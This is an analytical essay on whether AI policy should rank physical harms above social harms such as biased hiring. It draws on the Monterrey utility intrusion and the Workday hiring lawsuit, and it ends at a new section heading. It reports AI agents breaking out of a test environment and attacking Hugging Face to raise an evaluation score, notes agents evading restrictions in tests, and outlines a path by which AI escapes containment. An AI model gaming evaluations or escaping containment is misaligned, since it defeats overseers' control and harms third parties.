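# Physical harm compared with bias and other social harms as a priority in AI policy

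## Physical harm, social harm and what it means to rank them

Artificial intelligence can contribute to physical harms, such as deaths, injuries and damage to property, and to social harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and the spread of false information. Governments, companies and researchers disagree over whether AI policy should put physical harm first. The answer affects which laws legislators write, which tests companies run before releasing a model, and where research money goes.

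Two recent cases show how different these harms can be. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and worked through it using two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. According to *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, Claude wrote the attack tools and identified a server that linked the office network to the utility's industrial systems. The attacker then used Claude to try to guess the server's password. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

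The other case is a 2023 lawsuit alleging that Workday's AI screening software weeded out Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities when they applied for jobs at other firms. In June 2026 a federal judge let most of the disputed claims go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says its software looks only at job qualifications. Nobody has yet proved the allegations in court. A class-action hearing is scheduled for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

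The EEOC (2023), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, announced that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had agreed to pay $365,000 after its application software automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the agency's complaint described only a fixed age rule (women of 55 or older, men of 60 or older) and did not mention AI. For language models, even the direction of the bias is unsettled. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen models acting as hiring screeners, with more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. The one model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while later models favoured Black applicants or showed no gap.

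The water case and the hiring case are hard to compare. Dragos found no physical damage in Monterrey, but a successful attack could have affected a whole metropolitan area. A biased screening tool does harm one application at a time, and rejected applicants often do not know that the employer used AI.

### Physical and social, tangible and intangible

Physical harm means death, bodily injury, or damage to property and infrastructure, whether an AI system causes it directly or helps a person cause it. Social harm means harm to people's rights, opportunities, standing or shared institutions. Discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation are the usual examples. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, uses narrower categories in a guide for regulators. Its headings for consequential services, human rights and liberties, and social and democratic structures all fall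 under social harm in the broad sense. SCSP also puts physical and psychological health under a single heading, and psychological injury does not fit neatly into either kind of harm.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, published *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework for people who catalogue AI incidents. It draws a related distinction between tangible and intangible harm. An outsider can observe tangible harm as it happens, verify it afterwards and judge with certainty whether it occurred. Hoffmann and Frase suggest three categories of tangible harm: injury and other threats to people's health, loss of money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, in which they consider an algorithmic system implicated, fall into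 two of these categories because they killed 346 people and destroyed both aircraft.

Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, although its consequences may be visible. The suggested categories are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, damage to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who watches a violent video. An observer might see the child cry, but the child could be harmed without crying, and a week later nobody could confirm the harm the way a doctor can confirm a broken arm.

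Hoffmann and Frase had a practical reason for separating tangible from intangible harms. When CSET staff annotated about 100 AI incidents, they agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened at all. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a nuisance, while others would say that the referee or the fans suffered real distress. The tangible category therefore collects the harms that different people will count in the same way, which does not mean that those harms are worse. Hoffmann and Frase left severity, and how far a harm spreads, to later versions of the framework. A policymaker who works from incident data will find tangible harms better documented and could easily mistake that for greater importance.

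The tangible category is also wider than physical harm, mainly because it includes money. In 2019, scammers used faked media to take several hundred thousand dollars from a British firm, a tangible loss without injury or property damage. Relying on a risk model, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, which is a tangible harm, and the model disproportionately flagged immigrant families, which is an intangible one. A rejected job applicant's lost wages are tangible too. Physical harm is always tangible, but social harm often brings tangible losses as well. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that separating tangible from intangible effects, and direct from indirect ones, is harder than it first looks.

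### How a model can enable physical damage

Some AI systems cause physical harm directly. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. The car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised the person too late.

In a case like Monterrey, the route to damage is longer. A model supplies code or advice, and a person, or a program acting for that person, uses it to break into a computer network. The intruder uses the network to reach a controller, a small industrial computer that runs pumps or valves, and sends it a harmful command. Equipment then breaks, or the water becomes unsafe and people fall ill. Calling AI an enabler of physical harm means claiming that it contributed to at least one of the early steps and that the later steps depended on that contribution.

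Hoffmann and Frase attribute a harm to AI if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently, even if the AI was not the only cause. They exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check and the train's AI played no part. They do not require a malfunction, since a user can deliberately cause harm with a system that works exactly as its developer intended.

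The test is easy to apply to the Uber but much harder to apply to an attacker, who might have succeeded without help. The amount a model adds to what a person could already do is usually called uplift. In the Monterrey case, Dragos judged that the models contributed no new technique against industrial equipment and relied on publicly available methods. But they added speed and background knowledge. Work on attack tools that would normally take days or weeks took hours, and an intruder who showed no real understanding of industrial systems was still able to find one.

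US agencies have since described a similar pattern. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned in August that unidentified attackers were preparing to use AI-generated scripts to exploit Siemens controllers in the United States. Their targets included water treatment, energy and chemical plants, and the possible effects ranged from stolen data to equipment damage and safety incidents. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies thought AI had sharply cut the expertise and time such scripts require, and that the attackers were probably still doing reconnaissance. Brian Proctor, who runs a firm that tests industrial security, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and thought the second half would take little to carry out.

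In July 2026 hackers hit water systems in several US states, and some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). These attacks show what damage to a water system involves, whether or not AI played a part in them.

Hoffmann and Frase also separate a harm event, where harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, where it did not occur but reasonably could have. The intrusion was a harm issue for Monterrey's water supply. In the wider campaign against Mexican government bodies, the attacker stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. This was a harm event, and the harm was a loss of privacy, which is a social harm.

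Hiring software can also cause harm through a series of steps, from a model's score to an employer's decision to a lost job. Workday defends itself partly by arguing that its tools do not make hiring decisions. Physical and social harms therefore both raise the question of how much responsibility an early contributor bears.

### Four distinctions under one label

People who argue about physical and social harm are often also arguing about when harm occurs, how often it occurs, and how concentrated it is. A catastrophic attack on a water system would cause physical harm, but it also lies in the future, would be rare, and would do its damage in one large event. The harm from a biased hiring tool is social, present, frequent, and spread over many small decisions. These four distinctions can also combine in other ways, as the table shows.

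| Kind | Timing | Frequency | Scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Future | Rare | One large event | An AI-assisted attack leaves a city without safe water |
| Physical | Present | Rare | A few large events | The Boeing 737 Max crashes |
| Physical | Present | Frequent | Many small events | Cars crash while a driver-assistance system is steering or braking |
| Social | Present | Frequent | Many small events | A hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one group |
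| Social | Present | Rare | One large event | A benefits agency's model wrongly accuses thousands of families |
| Social | Future | Rare | One large event | A government uses AI surveillance to entrench authoritarian rule |
| Social | Future | Frequent | Many small events | Convincing fakes slowly wear away trust in genuine recordings |

The way to find out whether physical harm matters more *because it is physical* is to compare rows that match in the other columns. That pairs driver-assistance crashes with biased hiring, and the attack on a city's water with entrenched authoritarian rule. These comparisons remove some of the apparent case for each side. Someone who ranks the water attack above the hiring tool because of its scale has the same reason to worry about authoritarian rule. If the hiring tool ranks first because its victims already exist, that reason also applies to driver-assistance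 crashes.

Frequency and scale need separate treatment because a difference in one can offset a difference in the other. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm if it happens. An event with a 1 percent chance each year of killing 1,000 people has an expected harm of ten deaths a year, the same as a fault that kills ten people every year. The question of whether policy should treat the two alike does not concern the distinction between physical and social harm.

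The scale of a harm can also affect whether it is recorded. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's categories and rates each reported incident on thirteen types of harm, with five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events. MIT gives the displacement of workers as an example. The number of events can also depend on what is counted. The Dutch benefits case is one event if the count is of faulty systems, but thousands if it is of families.

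### "Safety" and "ethics"

Much of the argument has taken place under the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that machines far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Engineers later turned that worry into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisors. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and its researchers concentrate on fairness and accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields are less separate than that figure suggests, since about half of the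 authors with two or more papers had published work matching keywords from both.

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024). In a reply quoted in Just Security's *Weighing the Risks*, the Distributed AI Research Institute urged attention to "very real and very present exploitative practices" at the companies building AI.

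The labels "near term" and "long term" don't match social and physical harm very well. Bristow and colleagues object to calling bias and inequality "near term", because they will persist for the foreseeable future, and to calling loss of control over AI "long term", because it could do serious harm within a decade. They add that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. An attack on a water utility also fits the stereotypes poorly, because it is a physical harm that could happen this year, carried out by an ordinary criminal or a hostile state.

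### What "priority" can mean

Prioritizing physical harm might mean giving it a larger share of money and staff. For example, a government institute could assign most of its testers to cyberattacks and only a few to discrimination. The sensible split depends on how much one more tester would achieve on each problem, so a grave harm that many people already work on may deserve less new money than a lesser one that almost nobody works on.

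Priority might instead mean stricter legal duties. Legislators could require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, while leaving biased hiring to existing discrimination law. Some recent US statutes tie duties of this kind to "catastrophic risk", which they define by deaths or property damage. Whether that is reasonable depends on who can prevent each harm and how well older laws already cover it. Just Security makes the related point that different institutions are best placed to deal with different AI risks, so several can work at the same time.

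In the most demanding sense, ranking physical harm first means that preventing it takes priority whenever the two conflict. Suppose a company could catch more would-be attackers by scanning every user's private conversations. Neither extra staff nor a division of labour between agencies would remove the conflict. Somebody would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a given reduction in the risk of an attack. A rule that preventing physical harm always takes priority would permit the scanning even if the reduction were tiny.

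A legislator could put physical harm first when allocating money but not in the other senses. That legislator might want most new testing money to go to cyberattack risks, but also want the law to bind hiring tools as tightly as the most capable general-purpose models, and vote against the scanning.

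## The case for putting physical harm first

People who want AI policy to put physical harm first argue that many people could die, that death cannot be undone, that the state has a duty to protect its citizens against violence, and that people widely agree that deaths count as harm. They also say that discrimination is already unlawful, whereas no older law covers a model that helps somebody build a weapon. Some of these arguments support prioritising large or irreversible harms, and many physical harms are neither.

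### Scale and probability

In 2023 the best-known versions of the argument from scale concerned human extinction. When Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that extinction was not a distant prospect, and that after it "all these other issues cease to even matter". Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks of language models that Timnit Gebru had described in a paper that led Google to fire her. Hinton thought that digital intelligence might replace humans as the most intelligent beings, and called this "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes both remarks and objects that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

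Tegmark is right that nobody would suffer from surveillance after extinction, but his remark leaves out how likely AI is to cause extinction. An asteroid impact could also cause it, and few people conclude that governments should work on asteroids before anything else.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison depends on the probability of an attack. Suppose that an AI-assisted attack would kill 100,000 people, and that a fault in some AI product is certain to kill 200 people every year. If the attack has a yearly probability *p*, its expected harm is 100,000 × *p* deaths a year. This equals 200 when *p* is 0.002, or one attack every 500 years on average.

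| Yearly probability of the attack (invented) | Average time between attacks | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 200 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1,000 | Five times as many |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 200 | Equal |
| 0.02% | 5,000 years | 20 | One tenth |
| 0.002% | 50,000 years | 2 | One hundredth |

The attack would kill 100,000 people in every row, so knowing the death toll is not enough to tell whether it is a bigger problem than the faulty product. Ten years without an attack would not settle the question either. The chance of that is 98 percent if the annual risk is 0.2 percent, and still about 90 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent.

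The two sides of the comparison also have to measure the same thing. If the attack would have a 0.15 percent chance of happening each year without AI, AI accounts for only the remaining 0.05 percentage points, or 50 expected deaths. And no policy removes a whole risk. A rule that cuts the probability of the attack from 0.2 to 0.18 percent prevents 20 expected deaths a year, while a recall that fixes half of the faulty products prevents 100. The recall should then come first, even though the two problems are equally large.

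The calculation works because it compares deaths with deaths. If the 200 deaths were instead 200,000 unfair job rejections, nobody could calculate a break-even probability without first deciding how many rejections are as bad as one death. The scale of the harms doesn't determine that number. We can use scale to rank a large, uncertain physical harm against a small, certain one, as here, but a social harm of the same size would rank just as high.

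### The warnings of September 2026

In 2026 people inside the leading companies made the argument from scale far more urgently. One cause was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by AI agents that ran on OpenAI's models and had broken out of a test environment. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

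On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). This is a very strong claim, since it ranks AI above nuclear weapons as well as above bias. He criticized the companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

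Critics often dismiss such warnings as marketing by companies that want their products to sound powerful. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answers the charge of a financial motive in his case, but it doesn't affect whether he is right.

Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His full statement, as quoted by TheWrap, is narrower than the headlines suggested. He considers the risk from present models low, but worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from systems that improve themselves. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping such a system aligned with human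 intentions.

In an essay titled "We must pace the frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support for slower development. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei stressed that AI moves much faster than politics. Four years ago models could hardly program at all, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI developers. If that pace continues, a legislature that waits for a first disaster before acting may pass a law for technology that is several generations old.

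Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI kills roughly eight billion people within a decade implies 800 million expected deaths, or 80 million a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes. Anyone who accepts the estimate, even to within a factor of ten, has little reason to compare that risk with biased hiring, car crashes or attacks on water systems. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether to accept the estimate.

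Daniel Castro rejects it in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published a week after the resignation. He notes that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already joined hundreds of others in 2023 in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The 10 percent figure was new, and Castro argues that it has no empirical basis. No AI system has set out on its own to eliminate humanity, so there is no record for calculating a frequency, and no model converts present capabilities into a probability of extinction.

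Castro also describes five steps that extinction would require. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome whatever physical and institutional obstacles remain. The probability of the whole chain depends on the probability of each step. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent a step, the chance would be 3 percent, and at 10 percent a step, 1 in 100,000. These numbers are also invented, but they show why Castro's description of the chain does not refute Hubinger, and why Hubinger's total is hard to assess without the steps behind it.

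The two men disagree less about nearer dangers. Castro treats cyberattacks as a measurable risk and wants a coordinated national effort to defend against them with AI. Someone can therefore reject the extinction estimate and still treat one kind of physical harm as a high priority.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

With eight billion lives at stake, a 1 in 40 million chance of extinction each year is as bad, in expected deaths, as 200 certain deaths a year. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 40 million from one of 1 in 40 billion. If expected harm is all that matters, then anyone who can describe a large enough disaster that cannot be ruled out could justify spending the whole budget on preventing it.

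Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007 and Nick Bostrom popularized. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomically large reward. You think he is lying, but if you admit any chance that he isn't, he can raise the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of your wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, but they disagree about what. Castro makes a similar point with historical cases. Engineers once imagined self-replicating nanomachines that would consume the world, and some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the planet.

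The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that the people who issue these warnings do not believe the probabilities are tiny. Ten percent in a decade is about 1 percent a year. Governments already prepare for risks well below even the 0.2 percent in the earlier example. The Netherlands long built the sea defences of its most populous coast to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years, a yearly chance of 0.01 percent.

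When people worried that a particle collider might create a dangerous black hole, physicists could point to evidence that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without doing so. AI has no comparable natural experiment, so its risks are more uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason for research, but it does not by itself make the probability of harm high.

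A workable rule is to consider the size of a harm only when there is a causal route to it and evidence for at least some of the steps. An AI-assisted attack on a water utility meets that standard, because in Monterrey an intruder using Claude got as far as guessing at the password of a server connected to the industrial systems. Extinction meets it only in part, because researchers have seen AI agents evade restrictions in tests but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The objection therefore defeats the argument that the barest possibility of extinction should outrank everything else. It does little against a claimed probability of 1 in 500, which has to be judged on evidence about how likely such events are.

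### Deaths and pathogens cannot be taken back

A court can order an employer to pay lost wages or reconsider an application. The iTutorGroup settlement came to less than $1,830 for each rejected applicant, and whether or not that was fair, money replaces part of what a lost job costs. No court order can help an applicant who has died. A pathogen is worse than most weapons in this respect because it copies itself. Once it is spreading among people, nobody can recall it, and the harm keeps growing after the attacker has stopped.

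Tegmark's remark about extinction is perhaps more convincing as an argument about irreversibility than as one about scale. A society can study a mistake and change its laws only if it survives. Altman's wish to give society time to prepare rests on the related idea that delay has value when a later correction might be impossible.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this idea in 1974, in work on whether to develop wild land. They showed that a choice that closes off later options must meet a higher standard if better information is coming. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has trained a model that has a 90 percent probability of being harmless. Publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, would bring a benefit of 20 if it is harmless and a loss of 150 if it is not, because nobody can retrieve the copies. Publishing today has an expected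 value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3, so it looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is harmless, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 18, then waiting is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, because the company would publish only a harmless model.

If the company instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to 5. Releasing at once is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, slightly better than waiting. Release becomes the better choice because the company can undo it, even though the model is just as likely to be dangerous.

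Irreversibility is a good argument, but it does not separate physical harms from social ones. A burst pipe is a physical harm that a repair crew can fix in a day. The theft of civilian records in Mexico is a social harm that nobody can reverse, because strangers can't be made to forget what they have seen. AI surveillance that made a government impossible to remove would also be hard to reverse. Irreversibility justifies special treatment for deaths, self-spreading disease and a few social harms, but not for damaged property.

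### Protection from violence as a first duty of the state

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people accept a ruler's power in exchange for protection from one another. On this view, a government that leaves its citizens exposed to violent death has failed at the task it exists to do, however well it does everything else. Privacy, a fair press and freedom from discrimination all depend on people being alive and reasonably secure.

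Human rights law gives some support to putting physical harm first. The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to suspend many rights in an emergency, but not the right to life, except for deaths in lawful acts of war. The right to privacy is weaker, since governments may interfere with it to protect public safety. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, whose office also deals with discrimination, urged countries to secure "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI before it was too late, according to Fortune (2026). The British government had set similar priorities in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit.

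American constitutional law weighs against putting physical harm first. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not require a state to protect people from private violence, but the Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. An American can therefore sue the government for discriminating, but usually not for failing to stop an attacker.

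A more practical version of the argument, and probably the better one, is that if only the state can do a job, the state should make sure it gets done. A rejected applicant can hire a lawyer and sue, but no private person can search a suspected weapons laboratory, read intelligence reports, or check a model's answers against classified knowledge of how nuclear weapons work. This supports giving a government testing institute a heavy share of weapons and cyber work. It does not support leaving discrimination alone, because governments can discriminate too. In the Dutch benefits scandal, families needed protection from their own tax authority.

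### Agreement about what counts as harm

Legislators from opposing parties agree that a mass killing is bad, but they agree less about bias, since one side may regard the remedy for discrimination as discrimination itself. Even the trained annotators in the CSET exercise agreed more readily about deaths than about other harms, and the difference is much wider in politics. A law about deaths therefore has a better chance than one about bias of passing with votes from both parties and surviving a change of government.

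The best recent evidence for this argument is the response to Coxon's resignation. By the next afternoon, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, both Democrats and Republicans had expressed alarm. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who has pressed hard for the United States to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, asked for broad and swift regulation, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, arranged a briefing for senators. Until then, much of the public backlash had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centers.

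People who agreed about the harm still disagreed about the remedy. A week before the resignation, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the development of advanced models until a federal regulator set safety rules. Representative Ted Lieu wanted Republicans to take up a milder bill that would require every developer to be able to shut its models down. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank affiliated with Castro's center, called the proposed ban a "profound mistake". TheWrap quotes its argument that China would continue regardless, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the risk.

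Cruz and Sanders can both fear the same event and still vote against each other's bills. They may also differ about how likely it is. Agreement that deaths are bad still helps a legislator choose which bill to bring forward this year. But agreement is a poor guide to which harms matter most, because a harm that falls on a group with little political power will attract less of it, however bad the harm is.

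### Is discrimination already covered by law?

The last argument is about gaps in the law rather than the gravity of the harms. American law has prohibited discrimination for decades, whether a manager or a machine rejects the applicant. In April 2023 the EEOC and three other federal agencies jointly announced that their existing powers extended to automated systems. If they are right, the argument goes, a legislator who wants to fill gaps should write new rules for weapons and rely on existing law to address bias.

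Existing laws against discrimination are broad on paper. Federal statutes forbid employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin, disability or age (for people 40 and over), and other statutes cover housing and credit. These laws apply most easily when an employer sets an explicit rule, such as iTutorGroup's age limits. A machine-learning model usually contains no such rule, but it may lower applicants' scores for gaps in their employment history, which are more common among people who have been ill. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring-software case, allege this. Claims Journal reported that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let that claim proceed under disability law.

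Such cases depend on disparate impact, the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it hurts a protected group more, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court first recognized the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required diplomas and test scores that had little to do with the work and kept Black workers out of better jobs. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment statute in 1991, and it also applies under fair housing and equal credit laws, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains.

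A case under the employment statute has three stages. First, the applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Federal agencies have long used the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the most successful group's rate. A hypothetical tool that passed 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women would fail this test, because the ratio is 0.7. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

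In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this liability pushes institutions to rebalance outcomes along racial lines, and so violates the Constitution's promise of equal treatment. The concern is real, since an employer who fears a lawsuit over statistics may be tempted to hire by race. But eliminating disparate-impact liability removes the main legal remedy for unintentional bias, and most algorithmic discrimination would be unintentional.

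The order affects enforcement, but a president cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that opposes the order, reports that Trump told agencies including the EEOC and the Justice Department to "deprioritize" such cases, and pushed them to drop pending ones and ask courts to lift existing settlements. According to the National Association of Realtors, he also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws of the same kind.

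The EEOC has since followed the new policy. In 2024, under the previous administration, it filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs against Workday. It has now sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid discriminating by accident, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July 2026 the administration also moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers report the demographics of their workforces, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without these reports, disparities will be harder to notice.

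### What happened when applicants sued

That leaves private lawsuits, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the most advanced test of whether they can work. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received only rejections, some allegedly within hours. He sued in February 2023. The Dayton news radio station BIN 1340 reports that the court rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

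Workday's first defence was that it is not an employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software, and an agent counts as an employer under all three federal statutes involved. This extends the old law so that it can apply to the company that designs a tool as well as the companies that use it.

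In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective action alleging age discrimination. Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied in the order, reproduced by the legal research service Midpage, that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Whether the age statute protects these applicants depends on where they live. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under it. Those courts cover six states, including Illinois and Florida. Judge Lin took the opposite view, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to the docket summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse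 her at the end of the case.

The plaintiffs' larger difficulty is a lack of evidence. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the test data because the court ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Each customer chooses which features to switch on, and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' own expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

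Workday also notes that applicants describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence against bias than it sounds, because rejection is the normal result with or without AI, so applicants' stories would look alike even if the software were biased. Employers using Workday's system received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Only a comparison of scores across groups could reveal bias, and the plaintiffs do not have the age data to make one.

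Lin will hear both motions in March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. She has not ruled on whether the software discriminates, and it may not. But more than 80 percent of US employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys cited by Claims Journal, and there has been very little other litigation. Discrimination is already unlawful, but it is doubtful that existing law is enough, because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the part that matters most for algorithms and private plaintiffs have not yet shown that they can replace federal enforcement. Even if existing law were enough for discrimination, no federal statute deals with most misinformation, and the United States has no general privacy law.

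### The supposed gap for weapons

Older laws also cover weapons. Since 1990 it has been a federal crime to develop a biological weapon, or knowingly to help an organization or a foreign state to do so, and breaking into a utility's computers is also a crime. These laws apply to the attacker but would rarely apply to a developer whose model helped, because the developer would not have known about it. Victims could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty of care and that the attacker would have failed without the model.

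The stronger form of the argument is that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it could not pay for, because the company can lose at most what it owns. US transport officials value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, an attack that killed 100,000 people would do $1.3 trillion of damage, more than almost any developer could cover. By contrast, damages for biased hiring are usually small enough for a large software company to pay. This is a sound case for requiring developers to test for weapons risks before they release a model, and it would hold even if the discrimination statutes worked perfectly.

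## The case for putting documented social harms first

Much of this case took shape in a reply to the 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing. They named worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media that repeats old prejudices, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, which Gebru founded, published the statement.

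They wanted the law to make companies document their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants at automated borders and workers traumatised by filtering what models write.

The statement dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, which is harder to defend now that models write most of the code at the companies that make them. But the rest of the argument still holds, because someone who filters violent text for a living has the same complaint however capable the model is.

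### People whom AI is harming now

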